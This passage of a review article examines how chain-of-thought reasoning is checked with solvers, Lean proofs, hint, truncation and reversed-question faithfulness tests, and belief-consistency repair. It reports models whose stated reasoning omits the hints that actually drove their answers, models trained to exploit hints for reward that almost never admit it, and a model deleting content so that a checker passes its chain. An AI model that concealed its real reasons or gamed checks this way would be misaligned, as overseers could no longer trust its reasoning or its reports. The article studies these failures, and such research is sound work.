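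These labels depend on which premises are listed. Suppose the chain had claimed that Charlie is at most 15. Feng and colleagues mistakenly write that VeriCoT would report a conflict with the premise about ages. That premise only sets an upper limit of 18, and a 14-year-old satisfies both the premise and the claim, so the solver would find that the claim doesn't follow. To find a contradiction, it would also need the lower limit, that someone born in 2005 is at least 17 in 2023.

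One of the researchers' real examples has the same feature. In a logic puzzle about animals, the model correctly worked out that a mouse visits a rabbit, but said along the way that the only case of one animal eating another was the mouse eating the tiger. This is false, because in the puzzle the rabbit eats the dog. VeriCoT labelled the remark ungrounded because the premises it had collected did not include the sentence about the rabbit and the dog. "Ungrounded" therefore means "not supported so far", which includes statements that the source contradicts.

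### More chains pass, but accuracy hardly moves

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on questions from three datasets. The 400 ProofWriter puzzles are sets of made-up facts and rules, like the one about the mouse. The 340 biomedical questions from BioASQ come with research abstracts, and the 367 questions from SARA are about United States tax law. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the translating and supplied the premises. When a chain failed, the model received the solver's findings for each step and revised its reasoning. The table gives the results before and after this revision.

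| Questions | Chains that passed | Right answers among passed chains | Right answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% → 60.1% | 94.1% → 90.1% | 75.8% → 74.1% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% → 33.4% | 84.3% → 86.3% | 81.4% → 82.0% |
| SARA | 15.2% → 25.2% | 87.0% → 85.5% | 80.0% → 81.4% |

Most chains for the biomedical and legal questions failed even after revision, usually because a step was ungrounded. Still, VeriCoT passed far more chains than a version of Explanation-Refiner the researchers adapted for the same task. Before revision, that version passed 14.8% of the chains for ProofWriter, 6.8% for SARA and 1.5% for BioASQ.

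The researchers describe a pass as a strong predictor of a right answer, but their figures clearly support this only for ProofWriter. There, 94% of the chains that passed had the right answer, compared with 61% of the failed chains before revision, a rate that can be calculated from the researchers' figures. The same comparison gives 84% against 80% for BioASQ and 87% against 79% for SARA. Only about 86 BioASQ chains and 56 SARA chains passed, so these smaller gaps could be due to chance. In biomedicine and law, then, a chain's failure is weak evidence that its answer is wrong.

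This also helps to explain why accuracy barely changed. Most of the failed chains already had the right answer, so a better argument could not improve the score. After revision, there were about seven fewer right answers for ProofWriter, two more for BioASQ and five more for SARA. These are net figures, and Feng and colleagues don't report how many wrong answers the revision fixed or how many right ones it broke.

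A chain's reasoning can improve a great deal even if its answer stays the same. In the mouse puzzle, the model dropped the false remark when it revised the chain, which made the argument sound. In one chain for BioASQ, the model argued that certain channels in cell membranes could deliver large drug molecules. VeriCoT found a contradiction, because the model had also stated that these channels only let through molecules of up to 1,000 daltons (a unit of mass), and large drug molecules are heavier than that. The model then found another argument that passed VeriCoT's check.

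But a chain can also pass because the model has removed something worth keeping. One SARA question was whether a section of the tax code applied to Alice, an American employer who had paid Bob for farm work. The model's chain included a remark that there "might be jurisdictional implications" which the text did not address. VeriCoT's logic cannot express "might", so the step could not be translated. The model deleted the remark and the chain passed. The answer didn't depend on the remark, but a lawyer could well want to know about a gap in the statute.

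The higher pass rates show that the model can use a solver's findings to write chains that a solver accepts, but not how much of the gain comes from better reasoning and how much from wording that is easier to translate. Separating the two would require comparing the chains before and after revision. A test in which the model revises without the solver's findings would also help, since a second attempt alone might raise the pass rate. Feng and colleagues report neither comparison.

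Revision also produced more wrong answers with chains that passed the check. On ProofWriter, these rose from 2.7% of all questions (about 11) to 6.0% (about 24). Chains that passed only after revision had the right answer about 78% of the time, much less often than those that passed at the first attempt. One would expect this if a model that can't find the fault in its argument sometimes satisfies the checker anyway. A pass is therefore weaker evidence of a right answer when the chain needed revision.

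### Training on chains that passed

Researchers can also use a solver's verdicts to select training data. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on chains that Claude had written. Training on randomly selected chains left its ProofWriter accuracy unchanged at about 47%, while training on chains that had passed VeriCoT raised it to 51.1%. On BioASQ, accuracy was 78.5% with the randomly selected chains and 79.7% with those that had passed, a difference of about four questions.

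The small model's own chains were no more likely to pass after training on passed chains than after training on random ones. On BioASQ, 22.9% passed after either kind of training, compared with 22.8% before. On ProofWriter, the rate rose from 21.8% to 23.2% with passed chains and to 24.6% with random ones. The researchers attribute the gain in accuracy to passed chains having right answers more often. If so, the solver worked mainly as a filter for right answers. Where the right answers are known, comparing each chain's answer with them would work as well, so the solver is useful where they are unknown.

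They then trained the model further on pairs of chains for the same question, one that had passed and one that had failed. The method, direct preference optimization, raises the probability of the preferred text relative to the rejected one. The pass rate rose to 26.8% for BioASQ and 27.8% for ProofWriter, but accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Revision had also raised the pass rate with little effect on accuracy.

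### Premises made to order

Almost every chain that passes depends on premises that the language model supplied. When Feng and colleagues turned off premise generation in VeriCoT, the share of chains that passed before revision fell to 3.3% for ProofWriter, 2.9% for BioASQ and 0.6% (two chains) for SARA.

The language model supplies these premises after seeing the step they must support. The solver rejects a premise that contradicts the established statements, but it can't reject one that is merely false. For the claim that Charlie is at most 15, the model could add "people born in 2005 are at most 15 in 2023", and the step would follow. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their own example: VeriCoT might list "the sky is purple" as a premise the chain needs, and the solver would accept it.

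Their remedy is to have a language model judge the premises. It checked whether the source supports each premise taken from the question or a document, and approved 87% to 96% of them, depending on the set of questions. It found 84% to 93% of the common-sense premises acceptable, but only 77% to 81% necessary for the step, so about a fifth were superfluous. A superfluous premise that is true does no harm beyond giving the reader more to check, but a false one could support a later step that should fail.

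The judge is a language model with the weaknesses that Ling and colleagues found in ChatGPT, but its task is easier because it judges single sentences in plain English. A person can check them too. The list of these sentences may be VeriCoT's most useful output, even for chains that fail. Without it, a reader would have to notice that an argument about Charlie's age relies on a rule about birth years.

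### Mistakes in translation

A failed translation is easy to detect when the solver can't process a formula. Quan and colleagues returned the error messages to the model, which reduced the number of translations with syntax errors by 55% to 69% after at most three rounds. A follow-up, *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (2025), adds a program that analyses the grammar of each sentence before the model translates it. This method needed on average 31% to 59% fewer calls to the language model than Explanation-Refiner to repair an explanation.

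A well-formed formula with the wrong meaning is a more dangerous mistake, because the solver then gives a correct verdict on a different statement. The Charlie example contains a small mistake of this kind. The conclusion is that Charlie qualifies for benefits in 2023, but the formula, Qualifies(charlie), omits the year. This is harmless for a question about 2023, but if the same chain went on to discuss 2030, when Charlie will be over 21, the list would still contain the statement that he qualifies.

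Ambiguous words cause the same problem. Ling and colleagues describe a question about how many pennies a girl has when she also owns ten quarters. ChatGPT read "pennies" as an amount of money, converted the quarters, and found no error when it checked its own work. A solver would also miss the mistake if the translation used the same reading, because the arithmetic is valid. Feng and colleagues say that VeriCoT can prove that the formulas follow from the premises, but not that the formulas match the English or that the premises are true.

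*SymDiag* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to determine whether a step fails because of the reasoning or because of its translation into Prolog, a programming language based on logic. A language model writes each chain as a Prolog program in two ways. In one, it translates the text directly. In the other, it first restates each step more strictly, spelling out hidden assumptions, and then translates the restatement.

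An auditing component then compares the two programs. If they contain very different facts, or turn the same sentence into incompatible claims, it flags the translation as suspect. It also makes small changes that the text allows, such as renaming a variable or loosening a constraint that the text never stated. If the failure disappears, SymDiag records a translation error. Otherwise it records a reasoning error, with evidence such as a counterexample or a missing premise. The model then corrects that step or, if later steps depend on it, rewrites the chain from there.

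The test used 240 chains that people had checked, 30 from each of eight sets of questions. A chain counts as "faithful" if its answer is right and no step has a demonstrable defect. The term refers to whether the reasoning is sound, not to how the model reached its answer. SymDiag achieved an F1 score of 70.7 out of 100 at telling faithful chains from the rest, where F1 accounts for both false alarms and missed cases. It did better than both a language model acting as judge and a method that only looked at the final answer. Removing the auditor lowered the score substantially.

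Before any auditing, 46.6% of cases failed. Translation errors, meaning syntax errors in the Prolog program, accounted for 20.1% of cases, and programs that did not run properly for 5.5%. The researchers attribute the other failures, 21% of cases, to logic. After three rounds of feedback from the auditor, 81.4% of cases passed and translation errors were close to zero. Nearly all the programs were then well formed, though they did not necessarily mean the same as the original sentences. Failures attributed to logic still made up more than 17% of cases.

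Cui and colleagues don't report how often the auditor blames the right cause, which is what a user would most need to know. It also probably misses some errors. One language model writes both translations, so it may misread "pennies" the same way in both, and the two will then agree. A chain also counts as sound if all its steps pass in just one approved translation. Comparing two translations can reveal that a sentence is ambiguous or that the model is unsure of it, but will probably miss a confident misreading.

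### Proofs in mathematics

Mathematics avoids much of this trouble because its terms have exact definitions. Mathematicians have also written large libraries of definitions and theorems in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. Lean checks that every line of a proof, however long, follows from earlier lines or from the library, so a model normally can't add a convenient premise from common sense.

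Language models now write proofs faster than people can read them. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford University works on First Proof, which tests models on mathematical problems. He said in the Scientific American article *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that one lesson of the first round was how difficult it can be to check the results. A model can make mistakes that no person who understood the vocabulary would make, so experts may not think to look for them.

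In August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten long-standing mathematical problems, and Willison (2026) reports that Lean proofs accompanied them. On 6 October 2026, it released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. Only about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and that OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

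The warning proved justified within a day, when OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction in two more that depended on it, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. An entailment tree can fail in the same way, because one bad step undermines everything built on it.

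Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of OpenAI's model-written manuscripts to be right or repairable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the proofs that Lean has not checked (Infobae, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026). Alex Townsend of Cornell University said that OpenAI should have announced the checked manuscripts first (Infobae, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026). Both care whether a machine has verified the proofs, and neither objects to model-written proofs as such.

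Even a Lean proof has to match the text that people read. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow, together with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the two don't match, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, Lean has not checked the argument in the paper.

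## Testing whether the stated chain is why the model answered as it did

A solver can verify that an answer follows from a chain of statements, but not that the model gave the answer because of them. A model can pick an option by a shortcut, such as agreeing with an opinion in the prompt, and still write a valid argument for it, so researchers run experiments to look for shortcuts.

### Faithful systems and faithful models

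Entailer partly guarantees that the stated chain is why the system, meaning the model and a program outside it, answered as it did, because the program selects the answer with the best-scoring proof. In the armor example, the program chose the armor because its proof scored 0.90. If the model had given "metals conduct electricity" a much lower score, the program could have chosen the rival option.

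Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023) make the same claim in *Language Models with Rationality* about REFLEX, a system that reduces contradictions among a model's beliefs and takes its answer from the result. They say its explanations are faithful to the overall system, but they explicitly make no claim about how the language model inside it reasons.

Entailer's chain doesn't show why the model scored a premise at 0.97 or why it proposed that premise and not another. A bias in the scores could decide the answer without appearing in the chain. The chain also doesn't explain the answer the model gives without the program, which is often different. The guarantee doesn't hold if the program can fall back on that direct answer, as in the combined version that Tafjord and colleagues tried.

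An ordinary chain of thought lacks even this partial guarantee, because the same model writes the chain and the answer, and no outside program makes the answer depend on the chain. VeriCoT can check such a chain, but the answer still comes from the model. To test whether the answer depends on the chain, researchers change the model's input and see what happens to the answer and the reasoning.

### Planting a hint

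If researchers know what caused an answer, they can check whether that cause appears in the model's chain of thought. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this test to Miles Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added misleading cues to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues changed the models' answers but did not appear in the chains of thought.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) applied the test to reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. It measured how often a model mentioned a hint that had influenced its answer. Young reports rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

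Young then tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each type of hint. All the hints for a question pointed to the same wrong option, chosen at random. In one hint, a Stanford professor believed this option was right. In another, the model had supposedly chosen it in an earlier conversation. Others presented it as the answer key in the question's data, as the answer an automatic grader expected, or as something learned through unauthorized access to the key.

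Young counted only the 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the hinted option. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the chain acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no clear link to model size. The chains acknowledged hints involving unauthorized access in 79.4% of cases, hints citing a professor in 53.9%, and hints citing a supposed earlier answer in 35.5%.

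The last figure may be too low, because some of the 650 switches may have had nothing to do with the hint. The model switched its answer in only about 11% of trials with the supposed earlier answer, compared with 54% with the unauthorized access, and a model can change its answer just because the prompt has changed slightly. If the hint didn't cause a switch, the model was right not to mention it.

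A user who saw only the final answer would also rarely learn about the hint. In a rougher count based on keywords, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts referred to the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and zero. Young sees this gap as suppression, but a simpler explanation is that a final answer is a summary and leaves out most of the reasoning.

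### What counts as admitting a hint

DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints in 74.8% of Young's cases, nearly twice the rate that Chen and colleagues reported. Young used more explicit hints and a judge with a broader standard, and the model may have changed between the two studies.

The choice of judge alone can greatly change the measured faithfulness rate. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, scored the same 10,276 chains in three ways. A keyword search found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of them. Adding a panel of three language models to review the chains without a match raised the figure to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, which had to decide whether the answer depended on the hint, gave the 69.7% reported above.

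The disagreement was greatest for the professor's opinion. Keywords and panel together gave a faithfulness rate of 97.3%, while Sonnet gave 53.9%. The models almost always mentioned the professor, but Sonnet often judged that they had not relied on him. The ranking of the models also changed, with Qwen3.5-27B first by one method and seventh by the other. A single faithfulness rate therefore means little unless the reader knows how the researchers scored it.

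A chain that doesn't mention a hint may be incomplete but otherwise accurate. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues this from tests on models with 3 to 8 billion weights. By the hint test, at least 80% of the relevant chains were unfaithful. The researchers then substituted three dots for the chains that had failed. In many of their experiments the answer changed in more than 20% of cases, and in one experiment in 60%. In those cases, the chain had influenced the answer even though it omitted the hint. For example, a hint could lead a model to recall facts that favour one option, and those facts could then lead it to the answer.

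Zaman and Srivastava also had the models write many chains for each question. With 16 chains, one model mentioned the professor at least once in close to 90% of cases. They take this as a sign that short explanations leave things out. But a model that mentioned the professor in just 13% of its chains would do so at least once in 16 independent chains about 89% of the time. Most users see one chain, and if it omits the factor that decided the answer, it misleads them whether it counts as unfaithful or incomplete. Extra chains made little difference when the hint was hidden in the question's data or in marks beside an option.

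The hint test can therefore fail a chain that did contribute to the answer. It can also pass a chain that mentions the professor but omits every other influence on the answer, because researchers check only for the hint they planted.

### Cutting and altering the chain

Researchers can test for dependence more directly by damaging the chain. If the model gives the same answer with most of its reasoning missing, it probably didn't need that reasoning. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They collected 100 chains for each question, cut each chain off after each sentence in turn, and had the model answer from what was left.

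In a second test, another model rewrote one sentence of the chain to include a mistake, and the original model continued from there. One problem stated that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four. The original model first multiplied the two figures and got the right answer, 7.2%. After the other model changed the 24% to 20%, the original model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%, although 7.2% was slightly closer to 6%. The chain clearly affected the answer to this problem.

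The effect varied greatly across the sets. The table shows five of the sets, and its columns for cuts and mistakes give roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over the places where the researchers intervened.

| Questions | Changed after a cut | Changed after a mistake | Right without a chain | Right with a chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 44% | 52% | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 26% | 31% | 42% | 43% |
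| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 11% | 20% | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 7% | 15% | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 2% | 7% | 96% | 96% |

The model's answers depended on its chain for algebra but hardly at all for easy science questions, most of which it could answer without one. On LogiQA, the chain often changed the answer but barely improved accuracy.

Larger models also relied less on their chains. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after writing a chain more often than the one with 175 billion did. On addition problems, reliance fell as the sums got easier and as the models got larger. A chain is thus most likely to influence the answer when the question is hard for the model answering it.

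Lanham and colleagues also tested whether a chain helps only because its words allow extra computation. They replaced the chains with rows of dots of various lengths, and accuracy did not rise. The benefit also did not seem to come from information hidden in the wording, because accuracy stayed about the same when another model paraphrased the chain without seeing the question. These results count against two ways a chain could be unfaithful, but only for this model and these questions.

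Splitting a question into subquestions can make a model's answer depend more on its stated reasoning. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), researchers corrupted a model's reasoning and checked whether its final answer changed. The answer changed much more often when the model had broken the question into subquestions and answered those first than when it had used an ordinary chain of thought.

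### When the answer settles early

Newer experiments track the model's answer as the chain grows. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this with DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B in three ways. They interrupted the model and made it answer immediately. They trained a probe, a small program that predicts the final answer from numerical activity inside the model. They also had another language model, the monitor, read the text so far and report whether that text indicated an answer.

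On exam questions that mostly require recall, the forced answers and the probe predicted the final answer well from the beginning, long before the monitor could. The models kept writing text that read as if the answer were still being worked out. Stopping once the probe was confident could cut up to 80% of the text with similar accuracy.

On graduate-level science questions, by contrast, all three methods started near chance for DeepSeek-R1 and improved together, which suggests that the model was using its reasoning to reach the answer. Boppana and colleagues measured the gap between the probe's and the monitor's rates of improvement. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.42 on the exam questions and 0.01 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS the contrast was weaker, at 0.44 and 0.23, so part of its reasoning on hard questions may still have played no role in reaching the answer.

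Backtracking and statements of sudden realization appeared almost only in chains where the probe's prediction shifted a lot. This is some evidence that they reflect real uncertainty, although they did not consistently occur at the same point as the shifts.

Interrupting a model after every step to find when it settles on its answer takes a lot of compute, so *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) also trains probes to detect that moment. But a probe only shows that the answer can be predicted from the model's activity, not that the model has already settled on it or what reasoning it used.

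An answer that doesn't change when the chain is cut is also ambiguous. The model may have gone through the same argument internally before writing it down, so the chain could still be accurate. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that answers mostly stayed the same with and without a chain when the model had a strong initial belief, whereas unfaithfulness on its own was more likely when that belief was weak. Unchanged answers and unfaithful chains can therefore occur on different questions.

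The test with inserted mistakes can also mislead, because a model may notice the mistake, correct it later in the chain, and reach the original answer while relying on its reasoning throughout. If the answer does change, researchers learn that the chain affected it, but not why the model wrote the original chain.

### Asking the question both ways round

Tests that use planted hints or damaged chains are artificial, so the unfaithfulness they find might be rare in normal use. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for it with ordinary questions, asking models whether X is larger than Y and, separately, whether Y is larger than X. If the question is clear and the two are not equal, exactly one answer should be yes.

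One pair of questions concerned the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no, and its stated reason was that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. The same reasoning should have led it to answer yes when asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, but it again answered no, this time on the grounds that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents. Across 200 attempts at each question, it answered no to the first 99% of the time and to the second 63% of the time.

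The full test had 4,834 pairs and 15 models, with ten answers to each question. A pair counted as unfaithful if it met three conditions. The model had to be right at least 50 percentage points more often on one version than on the other. Its answers to similar questions had to lean towards yes or no by at least five points. And it had to do worse on the version whose correct answer went against that leaning.

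By this standard, 13.49% of GPT-4o-mini's pairs were unfaithful, as were 7.42% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's and 0.37% of DeepSeek-R1's. With a small allowance for extended reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had two unfaithful pairs, or 0.04%, and often declined to answer for lack of information. With a much larger allowance, it was slightly less faithful and sometimes made up reasons for answering yes or no.

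These rates can't be compared with the hint results because they are shares of all question pairs, while the hint results are shares of cases where researchers already knew that something had influenced the answer. The rates also depend on how ambiguous the questions are. Before Arcuschin and colleagues removed enough ambiguous pairs, their rates ranged from 3.2% to 19.6%.

A pair can fail without any hidden preference for yes or no, because different wording may lead the model to recall different facts, such as two release dates for the same film. Arcuschin and colleagues found that, in the typical model, about half of the unfaithful pairs involved inconsistent facts but no change of argument. Another 18% involved a change of argument with the same facts, which is harder to explain by recall. They also found signs of the bias inside models before the reasoning began, though they do not claim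 to have proved what caused the answers.

The test misses any shortcut that gives consistent answers. Suppose a model always assumed that the more famous of two rivers is longer, and then invented lengths to match. It would answer yes to one version and no to the other, so it would pass every time. The strict conditions also exclude smaller biases. The method only works for questions that can be reversed.

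### When a useful chain is enough

One reply to these results is that a chain can help people check an answer even if the model didn't use the chain to reach it. Mathematicians accept a proof because it is valid, whether or not it records how its author thought of the theorem. If a reader can verify every premise and every step without relying on the model, the answer is right however the model reached it. A Lean proof meets this standard if the formal statement means what the reader thinks it means.

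Arcuschin and colleagues make a more limited claim for ordinary chains of thought, which they consider better for finding reasons to distrust an answer than for certifying it. In one problem from the Putnam mathematics competition, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to find every positive whole number *n* for which 2*a*ⁿ + 3*b*ⁿ = 4*c*ⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. It correctly answered that only *n* = 1 works, but it had tried just one example for *n* = 2 before claiming that a "careful examination" ruled out all larger values.

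A reader can see that gap without knowing how the model found the answer. The model could detect it too, since it judged the same step invalid in a separate conversation. Finding no gap is much weaker evidence, because a model may write an equally convincing argument for a wrong answer.

Checking individual arguments is also not enough to show what influenced the model. Suppose a bank uses a model to assess loan applications, and the model rejects older applicants more often. The model could justify each rejection with a true statement about income or debt, and every argument could pass inspection. The bank would find the bias only by comparing applications that are identical except for age.

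Developers face the same problem when they read chains of thought to look for misconduct. Young reports that Chen and colleagues found that models trained into exploiting hints for reward mentioned doing so in less than 2% of their chains, so a developer who read only the chains would have missed nearly all of these cases.

If correcting the chain is supposed to correct the answer, repair also requires a causal connection between the two. In Entailer, lowering a false premise's score can change the answer because the program uses that score. In an ordinary chain of thought, correcting a false premise might well change the answer to an algebra problem, but the model would probably keep its original answer to an easy science question.

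## Finding and repairing contradictions among a model's beliefs

To repair an answer by changing a belief, someone must first find the false belief, often without being told that the answer is wrong. A contradiction is a useful clue. If a model affirms both "spiders give live birth" and "spiders do not give live birth", a program can determine that at least one of these beliefs is false without any knowledge of spiders.

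Starting in 2021, researchers built systems that collect a model's beliefs, look for conflicts among them, and change some beliefs to remove the conflicts.

### Rules written by hand

*BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) used a memory outside the model to store Macaw's answers to yes-or-no questions about 85 animals and plants. Macaw also gave a confidence for each answer. The researchers supplied 2,612 rules from public databases of common knowledge, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail" and "if X is a bird, X is not a fish".

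Every belief and every rule had a weight. Changing a belief carried a larger penalty if Macaw assigned it higher confidence, and breaking a rule carried a penalty equal to that rule's weight. A MaxSAT solver then found which beliefs to flip between true and false for the lowest total penalty.

For example, Macaw's beliefs included both "a pine is a plant" and "a pine is a vertebrate." Rejecting the first would have created new conflicts, because Macaw's beliefs also included "a pine is a tree." Rejecting the second carried a lower penalty, so the solver correctly rejected it.

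Kassner and colleagues took the rules whose premises the system believed and measured consistency as the share of those rules whose conclusion it also believed. The solver raised consistency from 72.5% to 96.0% and the F1 score for accuracy from 69.3 to 85.8.

Much of this gain in accuracy came from the rules, which contained knowledge that Macaw had failed to apply. Macaw accepted almost all the true statements but also many false ones, including that a poodle is a bathroom. Rules that separate dogs from birds and plants are good at removing such errors. The test also favoured the method, because the researchers labelled some statements by hand and derived other labels from the rules that the solver enforced, so an answer that broke a rule was likely to count as wrong.

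Even with good rules, the solver sometimes replaced a true belief with a false one. For example, Macaw correctly believed that a rat is not a cat, but it also believed that rats have tails and catch mice. Several weak rules counted these as signs of being a cat, and their combined weight made the solver change the belief to "a rat is a cat."

### Rules estimated by a model

Writing rules by hand is practical for a few dozen animals but not for every subject a model might be asked about. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh et al., 2022) replaces the rules with the judgments of a second model, trained to recognise whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. The system, ConCoRD, can also choose among several candidate answers. In one example, the first model's most likely answer is Tbilisi for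 the capitals of both Georgia and Afghanistan. The second model detects that the two answers conflict, and the solver changes the answer for Afghanistan to Kabul, another of the candidates.

The researchers tested ConCoRD on the BeliefBank questions with two sizes of Macaw. For the smaller one, consistency rose from 83.5% to 92.0% and F1 from 83.1 to 91.4. When they used BeliefBank's hand-written rules instead, consistency was higher, at 93.4%, but F1 was only 86.2. The more consistent set of beliefs was thus the less accurate one. (For the larger Macaw, ConCoRD's own rules gave better results on both measures.)

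Mitchell and colleagues also identified a bias in this kind of repair. Suppose a belief entails ten statements and the model wrongly rejects two of them. Keeping the belief breaks two rules, while rejecting it breaks none, because a rule with a false premise is never broken. A couple of errors may therefore lead the solver to reject a well-supported belief. They reduced this bias by scoring solutions higher when both the premise and the conclusion are true, which improved the results.

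ConCoRD compares statements two at a time, so it can miss a conflict among three or more. For example, "Ann is older than Ben", "Ben is older than Cara" and "Cara is older than Ann" can't all be true, although any two of them can. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) makes this point about pairwise checks in general. Its method finds groups of claims that can't all be true and removes enough claims to resolve every conflict.

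*Maieutic Prompting* (Jung, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) had GPT-3 explain why a statement might be true and, separately, why it might be false. For the claim that Captain Kirk is part of Star Wars, one explanation for "false" is that he is a character in Star Trek. The program then tested each explanation by presenting it and its negation to GPT-3. If GPT-3 accepted one and rejected the other, the program kept the explanation. Otherwise it repeated the process, generating explanations for and against that explanation, and it discarded branches that never reached a statement that passed the test. A solver then chose the most coherent set of true and false labels for the remaining statements and the original claim.

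Maieutic Prompting raised GPT-3's accuracy on CREAK, a set of true-or-false claims, to 85.2%, compared with 60.3% when it answered directly and 64.8% with a chain of thought. The solver probably accounts for only part of the gain, since another method that had GPT-3 generate relevant knowledge, without a solver, reached 75.4%. Jung and colleagues also used a separate model to judge how the explanations were related, so some of the information came from outside GPT-3. GPT-3's direct answers were not far above the 50% expected from guessing, which left plenty of room for improvement.

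### How REFLEX builds a belief graph

In REFLEX, a 2023 system by Kassner and colleagues, the model supplies both the statements and the rules, and the system checks that the model believes them. The model, also used in Entailer, is a version of Google's T5 with 11 billion weights. REFLEX leaves these weights unchanged and makes all its changes in a belief graph, a network of the model's beliefs and the rules that connect them.

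One test question is whether heating ice changes its chemical make-up, leaves a puddle or makes it colder. REFLEX looks for support for each option much as Entailer does, down to five levels. For "Heating ice will leave a puddle", the model's premises include "Heating ice will cause the ice to melt" and "Melting will result in a puddle".

REFLEX also adds the negation of each statement, such as "Heating ice will not leave a puddle", and looks for premises that would support it, so the model has to produce arguments both for and against each option. For every statement in the graph, REFLEX records the model's true-or-false label and its confidence in that label. Entailer on its own discards arguments with premises that the model labels false, but REFLEX keeps statements labeled false because the label may be wrong.

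Three kinds of rules connect the statements:

- An entailment rule says that if the premises are true, so is the conclusion. The model scores how confident it is in each of these rules.
- A negation rule says that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true.
- The multiple-choice rule says that at least one option must be true, and that preferably no more than one is.

The graphs have more than 350 nodes on average. The solver takes less than a millisecond per question, but building the graph takes about ten seconds when as many steps as possible run in parallel, and several minutes when they run one after another.

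In the ice example, the model believed that heating ice melts it, that melting results in a puddle, and that these two premises entail that heating ice leaves a puddle. Yet it rejected that conclusion. The solver found that accepting the conclusion removed the conflicts at the lowest total penalty, which gave the right answer.

### Choosing the cheapest repair

The same procedure can produce a true belief or a false one, depending on the numbers. Suppose a model believes "spiders give live birth" with a confidence of 0.7 and "spiders do not give live birth" with a confidence of 0.9. Rejecting a statement costs the model's confidence in it, and breaking the negation rule costs 1.0. (These numbers are invented.) The solver has four possibilities:

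| Statements labelled true | Cost |
|---|---|
| Both | 1.0 |
| Only "spiders do not give live birth" | 0.7 |
| Only "spiders give live birth" | 0.9 |
| Neither | 0.7 + 0.9 + 1.0 = 2.6 |

The repair with the lowest penalty correctly rejects "spiders give live birth". If the two confidences are swapped, the lowest penalty is still 0.7 and the resulting beliefs are just as consistent, but the repair now rejects the true statement.

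Other beliefs in the graph can also reverse the outcome. With the original confidences restored, the model might also believe "a spider is a rodent" at 0.8 and "rodents give live birth" at 0.95. Together these entail that spiders give live birth, and breaking that entailment rule carries a penalty of 0.9. Rejecting "spiders give live birth" now carries a total penalty of at least 1.5, which is 0.7 for the statement itself plus at least 0.8 for rejecting one of the premises or breaking the rule. Rejecting the true statement carries a penalty of only 0.9 and leaves the rest of the graph intact, so the solver rejects it. The false belief that a spider is a rodent has led the solver to reject the statement in which the model was more confident when asked directly.

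The solver can also resolve a conflict by keeping the beliefs and breaking a rule, if the rule is the weakest part of the conflict. REFLEX then removes the broken rule from the final graph. This is often right, because the model writes some bad rules. In one, the model inferred that spiders catch their prey with trickery from the premises that some animals do and that a spider is an animal.

REFLEX does not use the model's scores directly as costs, because most of the raw scores are close to 0 or 1. For a belief with confidence *c*, the cost of flipping it is

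cost = e^(9 × (*c* − 1))

The penalty for flipping a belief is about 0.41 if the model's confidence in it is 0.9, but only about 0.07 if its confidence is 0.7. The formula for entailment rules is even steeper, so breaking a rule in which the model has a confidence of 0.9 adds a penalty of only about 0.03. An entailment rule therefore has little influence unless the model is almost certain of it. Breaking a negation rule adds a penalty of 1.1, more than flipping any single belief.

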